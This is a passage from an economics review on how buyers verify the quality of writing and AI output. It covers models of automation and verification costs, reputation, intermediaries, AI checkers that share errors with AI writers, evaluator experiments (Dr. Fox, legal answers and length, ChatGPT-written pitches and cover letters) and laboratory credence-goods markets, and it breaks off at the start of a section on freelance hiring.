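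Cao also argues that better AI increases the pressure on skilled people, because its output is harder to distinguish from careful human work. But better AI also raises the average value of output. If poor reports improved from $40 to $60, the average value at λ = 0.4 would rise from $64 to $76, and good writers would stay. Better AI can therefore drive good writers out if it ends checks that were protecting them, but it may help keep them in where nobody was checking. If AI output becomes as good as human work, replacing the more expensive producers may be efficient. Cao accepts this for goods that people only consume, but not for knowledge, because later research builds on today's and people learn to judge work partly by doing it.

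Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the comparison to the whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) In their model, each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

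Firms can profitably automate a task when automation costs less than the human wage, and people can afford to verify the work when the task justifies the cost of checking it. Verification costs little for code that fails to compile, since the error shows within milliseconds. It costs a lot for a venture capital investment, which may take years to fail. Where verification is too expensive, firms may still use AI, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

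Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate but leaves the cost to verify unchanged, because only the first formula includes computing power. The prediction that AI will increasingly do work that people can't afford to verify follows almost directly from this modeling choice. Catalini and colleagues add that experts gain their experience by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, fewer juniors become experts and the cost to verify may rise. Both formulas are assumptions about how costs behave, not estimates of actual costs.

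They measure the problem as the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to verify. This can be misleading. If AI could cheaply do half of all tasks and people could afford to verify only the other half, the measure would be zero, even though nobody could afford to verify any of the AI's work.

### Reputation and repeat dealing

Good producers survive in many markets where buyers can't judge quality in advance. Akerlof lists several institutions that help, including guarantees, licences, chains and brand names. A brand name lets customers punish a seller by not buying again. He observes that chain restaurants are most common along highways, because travellers don't know the local restaurants and a chain is a safer choice than the average one.

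The report example shows roughly when this works. Suppose a client pays $80, so a good writer earns $10 on each careful report. A careless one would earn him $70, or $60 more. If the client would notice and never hire him again, he would lose $10 on every later job, so it pays him to be careful if he expects at least six more jobs from her. If she would notice only one careless report in three, he has to expect at least 18. At a price of $70, he earns nothing on careful reports, so he has nothing to lose by being careless.

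Reputation thus works only if the price exceeds cost and the buyer eventually finds out what she bought. Restaurant customers easily find out, but clients who buy legal opinions often don't. Reputation also does little for beginners, whom readers ignore in Kuhle's model. A refund guarantee helps them more. It is a costly signal of the kind Spence described, because a good writer can expect to pay little in refunds and a poor one can't. But a guarantee works only if somebody can show that the report was wrong. The same is true of legal liability, which economists have also tested in laboratory markets.

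### Intermediaries

A buyer can also leave the checking to someone else. Akerlof describes merchants as people who can recognise and guarantee good products, and can earn up to the difference between what buyers will pay and what sellers will accept.

Intermediaries are particularly useful when many people want the same work. Suppose that one report in ten is good and that a check costs $20. Finding a good report then costs $200 on average, which is more than it is worth to any single client. A publisher who sells 1,000 copies spends only 20 cents a copy on checking. A repair to one shop's checkout page has only one buyer, so the cost of checking can't be spread this way. An agency that checks many programmers can still get better at checking and remember who did good work.

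The client then has to judge the publisher's care, which she can't see either. This is easier if the publisher sells many titles and one bad report would hurt sales of them all. Akerlof also warns that such private institutions can concentrate power, with harmful effects of their own.

### Letting AI do the checking

The 2026 models would give different results if AI cut the cost of checking as fast as the cost of writing. Kuhle proves for his own model that readers check a wider range of authors, including less established ones, if the attention a check requires falls by a larger proportion than the cost of writing. In the report example, a fall in λ from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the break-even cost of a check from $12 to $3, so checking has to become four times cheaper to remain worthwhile. AI may well achieve this for simple checks, such as whether a cited source exists. Catalini and colleagues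 also see a way to make verification cheaper, using tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into something an expert can assess quickly.

A cheap check also has to be accurate. At λ = 0.1, even a free check is worth using only if it approves fewer than one in nine poor reports. An AI checker may not meet this standard if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the report, a danger Catalini and colleagues point out. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that, on one leaderboard, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

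He works out what shared errors would do to AI summaries of research. Suppose many papers address a yes-or-no question, and a summary reports the majority view. Careful authors are right 80% of the time, independently of each other, while the remaining papers all repeat one AI model's answer. If the AI is wrong, the summary is still correct as long as AI-written papers are less than 37.5% of the total, because more than half of all papers are then both careful and right. Above that share, the summary repeats the AI's error.

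Using AI as a referee makes this worse in the model. If the referee accepts every paper that agrees with it but only half of those that disagree, the limit falls from 37.5% to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of those that disagree, the summary repeats the AI's answer even when nobody has used AI to write a paper. Kuhle suggests letting summaries draw on papers that no referee has filtered, which would restore the 37.5% limit but not raise it.

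These limits depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that all AI-written papers give the same answer. Authors who used different models, or did some of the work themselves, would make more varied mistakes. The second is that the AI referee judges papers only by whether they agree with it. A referee that could recognise good evidence would accept more of the correct papers that disagree with it, and could then help to correct the AI's errors.

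## Experiments on what evaluators reward

In the models above, buyers mostly know how informative a signal is and weigh it correctly. Experiments can test whether real evaluators do the same, because the researcher controls what they see and sometimes knows the true quality of what they are judging.

### An empty lecture and needlessly long words

Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973), in *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, had an actor lecture to professionals on game theory in the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. His material came from a magazine article for lay readers. The researchers coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions, and to add jokes and irrelevant asides.

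Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social work educators heard the lecture in person. Another 11 mental health professionals and 33 educators and administrators taking a graduate course watched a recording. All 55 filled in a short questionnaire. Favourable answers clearly outnumbered unfavourable ones, and one listener claimed to have read Dr. Fox's publications.

The study is weaker than its fame suggests. Nobody heard the same actor give a lecture with real content, so we can't tell from the ratings how much substance would have raised them. The questionnaire also asked mainly about delivery, such as whether the speaker was interesting and seemed interested in his subject, and a listener could honestly say yes to both after an empty lecture.

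For *The Dr. Fox Effect*, Ware and Williams (1975) recorded six lectures that combined three amounts of content with a lively or a dull delivery. Each student rated one lecture and took a test on it. Ratings reflected differences in content less well when the delivery was lively, but students who saw the lively lectures also did better on the test. In *Educational Seduction*, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry (1982) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that expressive delivery had a large effect on ratings and a small one on learning, while content had a small effect on ratings and a large one on learning.

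Two later papers make the students look less gullible. Marsh and Ware (1982) reanalysed one of these experiments, looking at each type of rating separately. When students knew beforehand that they would be rewarded for good test answers, delivery mainly changed their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while content changed their ratings of his knowledge. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original recording to new audiences, who also rated it well but, when asked, didn't think they had learned much. A single overall rating can therefore hide evaluators' ability to tell delivery from content.

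Polish does not always help a writer, and longer words can hurt. Oppenheimer (2006) tested the effect of longer words in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. In the first of five experiments, 71 Stanford undergraduates read excerpts from personal statements for graduate study in literature and decided whether to admit the writer. Some read the original, while others read versions in which Oppenheimer had replaced some or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonym in a thesaurus. The more complex the version, the less willing the students were to admit its author.

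The longest synonym is often the wrong word, so the students may have been punishing bad writing. Oppenheimer's third experiment partly addresses this problem. He replaced the long words in a real dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and readers judged the author to be more intelligent when they read the simpler version. In the fourth experiment, he changed only the font, and readers thought less of an author whose text was hard to read. In the fifth, the text came from a printer that was low on toner, which gave readers an obvious explanation for the difficulty. They overcorrected for it and judged the author more favourably.

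Each experiment had fewer than a hundred participants, and students judging short passages had little at stake. Oppenheimer also co-wrote a 2007 study in which a hard-to-read font made people reason more carefully, but Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 experiments on this and found no effect. Those experiments concerned problem-solving, so they don't refute his results on how readers judge authors, but they are a reason to be careful with small studies of this type.

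Oppenheimer's readers marked writers down for inflated language, although Dr. Fox's audience wasn't put off by his jargon. This may be because the actor playing Dr. Fox was pleasant to listen to, while the inflated essays were tiresome to read. Either way, evaluators respond to surface features, but they don't simply reward whatever looks learned.

### Lawyers and longer answers

Unlike students rating a lecture or an essay, the evaluators in *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) were experts in the subject. In the study, 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged AI-written answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as analysing a court's order on a motion to dismiss and revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour.

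There is no answer key for work like this, so the researchers created the differences in quality themselves. They instructed the model Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. They deliberately kept the differences subtle, and another model comparing the answers chose excellent ones over good ones only 69% of the time.

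Each lawyer chose the better of two answers on some tasks and scored each answer with a rubric on others. The rubric was a list of criteria and point values that legal experts had written for that task. The table shows how well each method recovered the intended order of the three levels. A rank correlation of 1 means the pooled judgments ordered the levels correctly on every task, and 0 means they did no better than chance.

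| Method | Better answer ranked higher, per comparison | Rank correlation after pooling judgments | Median time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 66.9% | 0.91 | 1.9 minutes |
| Scoring with a rubric | 54.2% | 0.15 | 4.7 minutes |

The lawyers did better by choosing than by scoring, and took less than half the time. In about three quarters of the comparisons between answers of different quality, both answers received the same points on a given rubric criterion.

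But the model had also written more when told to write better. The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of pairs the longer answer was also the one meant to be better, so always choosing the longer one would have been right that often. The lawyers' 66.9% shows that they didn't follow this rule closely, but it doesn't explain why they leaned towards the longer answer. They may have valued the extra analysis or just been impressed by the length.

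Yang and colleagues next reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent answer from each pair and had the model rewrite the intermediate one to be longer by the same amount. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the rewritten intermediate answer would have about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs, which they had already judged in their original form.

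| Comparison | Judgments | Chose the excellent answer when it was longer | Chose it when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

A simple model splits this result into two parts. Let L be the percentage points that the excellent answer gains from being longer, and Q the points it gains from everything else. If being shorter costs it as much as being longer gains it, then

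70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length would then account for about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage over a coin toss. With only 12 lawyers the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from about 44% to 94%.

The researchers stress that this result does not measure length bias. An answer three times as long may cover points a client would want that the short one missed. If the extra 2,000 words made the intermediate answer as good as the excellent one, even a lawyer with no length bias would choose the excellent answer only half the time, and most of the fall from 70.3% would reflect substance. Rewriting an answer to reach a word count could also make it worse in other ways, in which case the model would understate the effect of length. Separating length bias from substance would require long answers that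 an independent check had shown to contain no extra substance, and legal work offers few such checks.

In the original pairs, how much longer one answer was made little difference to the lawyers' choices. They chose the longer answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (962 words or more). They may have noticed which answer was longer without caring by how much.

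Length also confounds the comparison with rubrics. Longer answers were almost always better by design, so a method that let length influence the verdict would have looked more accurate. Under the simple model, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer only 57% of the time if length had been balanced, which is close to the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures come from different sets of judgments, and rubrics may reward length too, since a longer answer can meet more criteria. Still, the experiment is only weak evidence that experts judge substance better by overall impression than with rubrics. Yang and colleagues note that even the time saved may come partly from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

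The most experienced lawyers agreed least with the intended order. Those with at least 20 years in practice chose the answer designed to be better 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. They may have been less impressed by length, or they may have disagreed with the prompt's definition of an excellent answer. The intended order depends on that definition, so lawyers who disagreed with it weren't necessarily wrong.

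Pooling many opinions can make a weak tendency look like a strong one. If 17 judges each choose the better answer 67% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right more than nine times out of ten. This is how modest individual accuracy can produce a rank correlation of 0.91. But pooling would amplify a bias towards longer answers in the same way. Collecting more comparisons, as developers do for a reward model, averages out the judges' random errors but not the errors they share.

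### Applicants with access to ChatGPT

In the experiments so far, the researchers altered the work themselves, but two recent groups gave writers an AI tool and watched how evaluators responded. Because everything else about the decision stayed the same, such trials can show that AI changed how people judged a given set of applicants. They can't show how a whole market adjusts, because each evaluator only reads the pitches she receives.

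Cowgill and colleagues ran their trials in spring and summer 2023 with people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 343 writers, the job candidates had experience in either data science or management consulting, and the entrepreneurs in either retail or education. Each wrote a pitch in the field they knew and another in the field they didn't, presenting themselves as experts in both. They first wrote each pitch unaided and could then rewrite it with ChatGPT.

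The 801 evaluators had hired or invested in the relevant field, and each read eight pitches. They knew which pitches the writer had been able to improve with ChatGPT. For each pitch, they estimated the probability that the writer had real experience in the field, rated the pitch's quality from 1 to 5, and said how much they would pay for better information, which was a background check for hiring and market research for start-ups.

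With ChatGPT, the pitches' average score on a scale of linguistic sophistication rose from 53 to 70, roughly from the level of a final-year high school student to that of a final-year college student. Evaluators' average rating rose only from 2.83 to 2.91, and the ratings varied about 9% less. Experts' pitches scored 0.18 points higher than non-experts' without ChatGPT and 0.13 points higher with it.

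Evaluators thought 45% of the writers were experts whether or not ChatGPT had been available, so they seem to have discounted the improvement in the text. They also said they would pay 6–9% more for the background check or market research, an extra $2.10 to $2.40 on an average of about $37.

In their headline result, Cowgill and colleagues estimate that access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4–9%. The lower figure measures the evaluators' uncertainty, which is greatest when they put the probability that someone is an expert at 50%. The upper figure uses the logarithm of the squared error, with the truth counted as 1 for an expert and 0 for a non-expert. The plain squared error, which the theory uses, rose from about 0.304 to 0.308, a 1% increase that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

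The measures disagree because evaluators became more cautious. With ChatGPT available, the share of estimates in the most accurate category fell from 22% to 19%, and the share in the least accurate category fell from 17% to 16%. Taking the logarithm of the squared error gives most weight to the loss of very accurate estimates. With the logarithm, a rise in squared error from 0.01 to 0.09 counts more than four times as much as a rise from 0.49 to 0.81, but without it, only a quarter as much.

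The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. Someone who ignored every pitch and always answered 50% would have had a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT. Their estimates contained some information, since they gave real experts an average probability of about 47% and non-experts about 43%, but they were far too confident. In the model, uncertainty and squared error are equal on average, because the evaluator's beliefs are as strong as the evidence justifies. In the experiment, the uncertainty measure was about 0.17 and the squared error about 0.30. When people are this overconfident, becoming less certain doesn't necessarily make them less accurate.

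There is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT made these evaluators less certain, but weaker evidence that it made them less accurate. The design could also have affected the size of the changes. A few writers may have secretly used ChatGPT for the unaided pitches, which would make its effect look smaller. Writers always produced the ChatGPT version second, so some of the improvement in the pitches may have come from making a second attempt.

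The covariance between expertise and the boost from AI was −0.012 (p = 0.072), so if the true value were zero, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 7% of the time. With equal numbers of experts and non-experts, −0.012 would mean that experts gained 0.05 rating points less than non-experts, which matches the fall in their advantage from 0.18 to 0.13.

The average combines two opposite results. Among writers from English-speaking countries such as the United States and South Africa, the covariance was −0.034, so ChatGPT helped non-experts more. Among writers from countries such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea, it was +0.056, so ChatGPT helped experts more. Both estimates differ clearly from zero. Evaluators' errors moved in the direction the model predicts, rising by about 17% on the logarithmic measure for the first group and falling by about as much for the second.

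This may be because using ChatGPT well requires some English, and experts from non-English-speaking countries know at least the English terms in their field. For example, a Polish teacher pitching education software can tell ChatGPT what to mention and notice when it is wrong, but would find this harder when pitching a retail product. Consistent with this, experts in this group changed their pitches more than non-experts did once they had access to ChatGPT.

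The finding is still tentative. Country wasn't randomly assigned, so the groups may differ in other ways. The difference between the groups on the uncertainty measure wasn't statistically significant. Contrary to the model's prediction, average ratings also rose less where experts benefited more. For a client hiring abroad, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that AI-assisted proposals are worthless.

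### Better letters without more interviews

In *Labor market signals* (2026), Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues came closer to a real application than the experiments on Prolific, where evaluators weren't filling real jobs. They invited 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities who were in their last semester and looking for work to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Two recruiters from the chosen company graded each letter and CV and rated how likely they were to invite the applicant to an interview. The students could win up to €500, and recruiters could ask to be put in touch with good applicants.

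The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group had free access to ChatGPT 3.5 and a ten-minute lesson in writing prompts. The other group had a ten-minute lesson on LinkedIn, and the researchers blocked its access to ChatGPT and similar tools. The recruiters didn't know about the two groups.

Letters from students with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The clearest gains were in the introduction (0.25) and the closing (0.28). The sections on experience and motivation showed no significant improvement, although most students had asked ChatGPT for help with both. The weakest letters improved most, with introductions gaining 0.43 standard deviations near the bottom of the range and 0.08 near the top.

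The students with ChatGPT were not significantly more likely to get an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues' explanation is that ChatGPT didn't clearly improve the ratings that best predicted an invitation, which were those for the motivation section and for layout and clarity. AI help may make a standard closing paragraph nicer to read, but few recruiters invite someone because of it.

ChatGPT cut the number of language errors by more than a third, from about 12 per letter, but clarity didn't improve because ChatGPT also made the letters harder to read, partly by using longer words. Students who let ChatGPT lengthen their words did a milder version of what Oppenheimer did to his essays with a thesaurus.

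The experiment is too small to show that ChatGPT makes no difference to interviews. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of a higher interview rating to more than a doubling. The explanation is also uncertain, because motivation sections improved by 0.15 standard deviations and introductions by 0.25, and these gains are hard to tell apart with only 137 students.

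ChatGPT 3.5 was also a weak model by today's standards. Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, calls the results conservative for this reason in *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a news item from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. A stronger model would probably have larger effects, but it's harder to say which ones. It might write convincing motivation sections that win applicants more interviews, or it might make so many of these sections convincing that recruiters stop believing any of them.

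A second experiment looked at what happens when recruiters know about the AI help. According to the registration by Abbas Nejad (2024), *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs*, the researchers found 401 recruiters on Prolific rather than at the four companies. These recruiters graded some of the students' letters. The researchers told some recruiters which letters students had written with AI help, and told others only that some of the letters had been written that way.

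On average, the labels made no difference. But recruiters who saw them rated good letters written without AI more highly and were more likely to invite the applicants who wrote them. The labels made little difference for weak and middling letters. This pattern fits costly signaling, and it suggests that reliable disclosure would mainly benefit people who write well on their own. Without labels, recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters students had written with AI.

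Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used their results in a model of the labour market and estimated that AI-written letters could reduce the market's efficiency by up to 0.8%. That estimate depends on how firms in the model react when they stop trusting letters, and neither experiment measured that reaction.

An earlier and much larger trial found that writing help does get people hired. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) covers a 2021 trial of 480,948 jobseekers on an online freelance platform, where the tool only suggested corrections to text that people had already written. As Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out, the writing was also quite different. The résumés were about 70 words long, were mostly by people whose first language wasn't English, and had an error rate of 8.0% without help, compared with 2.8% in the Dutch letters. The tool may therefore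 have removed some of the noise that bad English adds to a signal.

But some of the extra hires may have come at the expense of jobseekers without the tool. If it moved one programmer from tenth to first on a client's list, it moved others down, and the client still hired only one person. Giving everybody the tool might leave the number of hires unchanged, even though the trial correctly measured the tool's effect on those who had it.

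## Experimental markets: which rules keep quality up

The evaluators in those experiments judged work that someone had already produced. In a market, sellers also decide how good to make the work, and the market's rules can change that decision. Economists study this by building small markets in the laboratory, where they can change one rule at a time and see every instance of cheating.

### A repair market with 936 students

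Dulleck and colleagues built a market for a credence good, described here as a repair. Each buyer has a problem that needs either a minor or a major repair, with equal probability. The seller posts a price for each repair, and the buyer decides whether to deal with him. If she does, the seller learns which repair she needs, then chooses which to do and what to bill, and she has to accept both.

A minor repair costs the seller 2 points and a major one 6. Solving the problem is worth 10 points to the buyer. The major repair solves either problem, but the minor one solves only a minor problem. If there is no deal, each gets 1.6 points. Each student played 16 rounds, always as a buyer or always as a seller, and earned a euro for every 4 points.

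The seller can cheat in three ways. He *undertreats* if he does the minor repair when the buyer needs the major one, and *overtreats* if he does the major repair when the minor one would do. He *overcharges* if he does the minor repair and bills for the major one. The table shows what each choice pays at the prices sellers posted most often, 6 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one.

| Buyer needs | Seller does | Seller bills for | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
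|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Major | Major | 2 | 2 |
| Major | Minor (undertreatment) | Major | 6 | −8 |
| Major | Minor (undertreatment) | Minor | 4 | −6 |
| Minor | Minor | Minor | 4 | 4 |
| Minor | Minor (overcharging) | Major | 6 | 2 |
| Minor | Major (overtreatment) | Major | 2 | 2 |

A buyer who ends up with 2 points can't tell whether the seller did an honest major repair, overcharged her or overtreated her. She notices undertreatment, because her problem remains.

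Dulleck and colleagues tested two rules. Under *liability*, the seller has to solve the problem, so he can't undertreat. Under *verifiability*, the buyer can see which repair the seller did, as when a mechanic leaves the old part in the trunk. The seller has to bill for that repair, so he can't overcharge, but the buyer still doesn't learn whether she needed it.

In theory, the two rules should work equally well. With neither, a selfish seller always does the minor repair and bills for the major one. That solves the buyer's problem half the time, which is worth 5 points to her on average, so she gains from buying only if the price is 3 or less. At a price of 3, the seller earns 1 point, less than the 1.6 he gets for doing nothing, so the market collapses, much as in Akerlof's model.

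Under liability, the buyer is sure of her 10 points and will pay up to 8. The seller charges 8 for either repair and does the right one because it is the cheapest he is allowed to do. Under verifiability, he can post prices of 6 and 10, which earn him 4 points whichever repair he does, so he has no reason to do the wrong one and the buyer can trust him to do the right one.

### What happened

The researchers combined the two rules with two features of the market. In some versions, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, which allowed for reputation. In others, buyers could choose among four competing sellers. This gave 16 versions. In the table, undertreatment is the share of buyers needing a major repair who got a minor one. Overcharging is the share of buyers needing and getting a minor repair who were billed for a major one. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains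 from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| Rule | Buyers can | Trade | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Average price paid | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither recognise nor choose sellers | 45% | 53% | 88% | 7.08 | 18% |
| None | Recognise | 63% | 56% | 62% | 7.14 | 27% |
| None | Choose | 73% | 73% | 79% | 5.35 | 13% |
| None | Do both | 85% | 64% | 62% | 5.80 | 14% |
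| Verifiability | Neither | 50% | 60% | – | 6.44 | 16% |
| Verifiability | Recognise | 60% | 38% | – | 6.60 | 30% |
| Verifiability | Choose | 88% | 53% | – | 5.19 | 34% |
| Verifiability | Do both | 93% | 36% | – | 5.58 | 46% |
| Liability | Neither | 82% | – | 75% | 7.77 | 84% |
| Liability | Recognise | 76% | – | 70% | 7.56 | 72% |
| Liability | Choose | 99% | – | 70% | 5.42 | 92% |
| Liability | Do both | 98% | – | 66% | 5.24 | 96% |
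| Both rules | Neither | 82% | – | – | 7.46 | 81% |
| Both rules | Recognise | 76% | – | – | 7.39 | 71% |
| Both rules | Choose | 98% | – | – | 5.44 | 88% |
| Both rules | Do both | 99% | – | – | 5.49 | 93% |

Liability worked almost as well as the theory predicts. Sellers still overcharged most of the time, but this cost buyers little because the two prices were usually close together. Without any rule, the market did better than predicted, partly because 27% of sellers did the right repair in every round. Buyers still averaged only 1.00 point a round, when they would have earned 1.6 by staying out. They learned this slowly. After a seller undertreated them, they traded in 32% of the following rounds, compared with 57% after a repair that worked.

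Verifiability on its own made almost no difference. Only about 4% of the time did sellers set prices that gave them the same profit on both repairs, so that they lost nothing by being honest. About 95% of their offers made the minor repair more profitable, as prices of 6 and 8 do. Even equal profits didn't make all sellers honest. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 points from either repair, while a buyer with a minor problem earns 6 from the minor repair and 2 from the major one. Sellers overtreated in 38% of these cases, perhaps because they disliked earning less than the buyer. Dulleck and colleagues conclude that asking the mechanic for the old part does little good, and note that two of them had earlier recommended it.

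Competition lowered prices and increased trade under every rule, but without liability much of the extra trade was in bad repairs. When no rule applied, the average price for a major repair in accepted offers fell to 5.73, which is less than the repair cost, so an honest seller would usually have lost money on it. Under verifiability, competition raised efficiency from 16% to 34%. Under liability, it mainly transferred the gains to buyers, and sellers earned less than if they had stayed out of the market.

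When no rule applied, reputation made buyers more willing to trade and reduced overcharging, but it didn't reduce undertreatment, so buyers gained nothing by trusting sellers more. Reputation was weak here because buyers knew only their own history with a seller, and a buyer with a minor problem couldn't find out how the seller would have treated a major one. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always detected cheating and reputation had a large effect.

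The experiment imposed liability by having the software remove the option of undertreating, so it measured the value of a rule that nobody can break. A right to sue is worth less, because suing costs money and can fail.

### Outside the laboratory

Overtreatment was rare in the basic version of the experiment, at 6% or less, but field studies often find it. The clearest case in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's 2020 review is a study by Gottschalk and colleagues, who sent a patient needing no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, 50 of whom recommended some. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several reasons why real markets differ, including prices set by someone other than the seller, uncertain diagnoses, and insurance. In an Austrian experiment in the review, the average computer repair bill rose more than 80%, from about €70, when the shop knew an insurer would pay.

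The field evidence on reputation and competition is mostly discouraging. Schneider took a car to garages and told some mechanics he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and others he was about to leave. The prospect of repeat business lowered the diagnosis fee by 37% but didn't improve the repairs. Fraud was less common among German garages with more competitors nearby, but in the Swiss study the number of nearby dentists made no difference.

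Telling the Swiss dentists that a second opinion would follow also didn't help much, as 27% still recommended treatment, compared with 29% of those who weren't told. In a laboratory experiment by Mimra and colleagues, second opinions did reduce overtreatment, but they made the market more efficient only when they were cheap. Another remedy is to have one expert diagnose the problem and a different one fix it. When Greiner and colleagues tried this in the laboratory, overtreatment fell by 26% but undertreatment rose by 19%, and the overall gain was small and statistically insignificant.

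Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that liability helps under a wider range of conditions than verifiability does, but that it may work less well in practice than in theory. A repaired car may break down again for an unrelated reason, and a long guarantee gives the owner less reason to look after the car.

### A lemons market for AI systems

Buyers of AI services face a similar problem. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, had 330 people make 30 decisions each about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, and they learned immediately whether the answer was right.

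Good systems were right 90% of the time, and poor ones were right 15% of the time according to the payoffs in the paper, although one passage gives 15% as their error rate. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. Some people saw only the systems' names (no disclosure), and others also saw each system's accuracy score on a test (partial disclosure). A low score always meant a poor system, but a third of the poor systems had high scores because the test didn't reveal their bad training data. A last group also saw the quality of the training data (full disclosure), which identified the good systems with certainty. The researchers tried full disclosure only with nine poor systems, on 30 people.

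The second and third columns below follow from this design. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so an average person should delegate only where the figure is above 55%.

| Poor systems out of ten | Correct when picking at random | Correct when picking a system with a high score | Decisions people delegated | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing scores |
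|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 (not significant) |

People delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were poor, and they learned little from 30 rounds of feedback about how common the poor ones were. The scores didn't significantly change how often people delegated, so the table pools those who saw them with those who didn't. But the scores did reduce the odds that a delegated decision went to a poor system, by about 90% when three systems were poor, 60% when six were and 55% when nine were.

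Erlei and colleagues estimate that going from three poor systems to six cost people without scores about 39 coins per ten decisions, and that the scores recovered about 25 of them. This is a little less favourable than their claim that partial disclosure can offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. With nine poor systems, a high score was wrong three times out of four, so people would have done best to ignore the market.

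Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions, or about three more correct answers. People still delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could pick a system that was right 90% of the time. They may have been overconfident or preferred to decide for themselves.

The study covers only the buyers' side of a lemons market. Prices were fixed and no seller could leave, so poor systems couldn't drive out good ones. The scores were also honestly reported, which may not hold for companies that publish their own test results. Because people saw at once whether each answer was right, the systems were closer to experience goods than to credence goods.

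### What carries over to writing and AI services

Much of what clients can demand from writers and AI companies is verifiability in the repair experiment's sense, meaning evidence of what work was done. A lawyer's time sheet shows that she spent six hours on an opinion, and an AI system's activity log may show that it opened forty sources, but neither shows whether the client needed all that work or whether it was enough. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that such records will do much to keep quality up by themselves, although its sellers were students with little at stake.

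Liability would do more but, like a refund guarantee, it works only if someone can eventually prove that the work failed. That is feasible when a checkout page stops taking payments, but much harder when a research report has gaps, because the writer can say the client didn't ask for what is missing.

Sometimes a thorough check can establish failure but costs too much to run on every job. A client can then check a random sample. Let p be the probability that she checks a given job, g the writer's gain from passing off poor work when she doesn't, and F the fine, meaning everything he loses if she catches him. Both are relative to what he would earn from honest work. Cheating gains him (1 − p)g − pF on average, so it doesn't pay when

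pF ≥ (1 − p)g

In the earlier example, a careful report costs $70 to write and a careless one $10, so g is $60. If the client checks one report in ten, the fine has to be at least $540. If a check costs $50, checking adds only $5 to the average cost of a report.

A refund alone is a weak deterrent. At a price of $80, a writer who has to refund the client for a careless report loses $10, and a careful report would have earned him $10. F is therefore only $20, and the client would have to check three reports in four. The fine can include lost future business, but that barely deters someone who can open a new account under another name. An AI system can't pay a fine, so the company that sells the system or the person who submits its output has to pay it.

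The condition also assumes that a check always finds poor work. If checks catch only half of it, p in the formula falls from 10% to 5%, and the fine has to rise to $1,140. Wrongful fines can also drive careful writers out of the market. If the fine is $540, one report in ten is checked, and checks wrongly fail a fifth of careful reports, a careful writer pays an average of $10.80 per report in fines, which is more than his $10 profit.

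## Freelance hiring before and after cheap AI writing

Clients on Freelancer.com spend their own money, unlike the students in those laboratory markets, but no researcher controls what changes on the site. Two teams of economists have used its internal records to study what happened to written proposals when AI made them easy to write.

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. The records contain every bid and proposal, the client's choice and later rating, and the time of every click. They show who used the site's writing tool, but not who used ChatGPT in another window.

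### Measuring tailoring and effort

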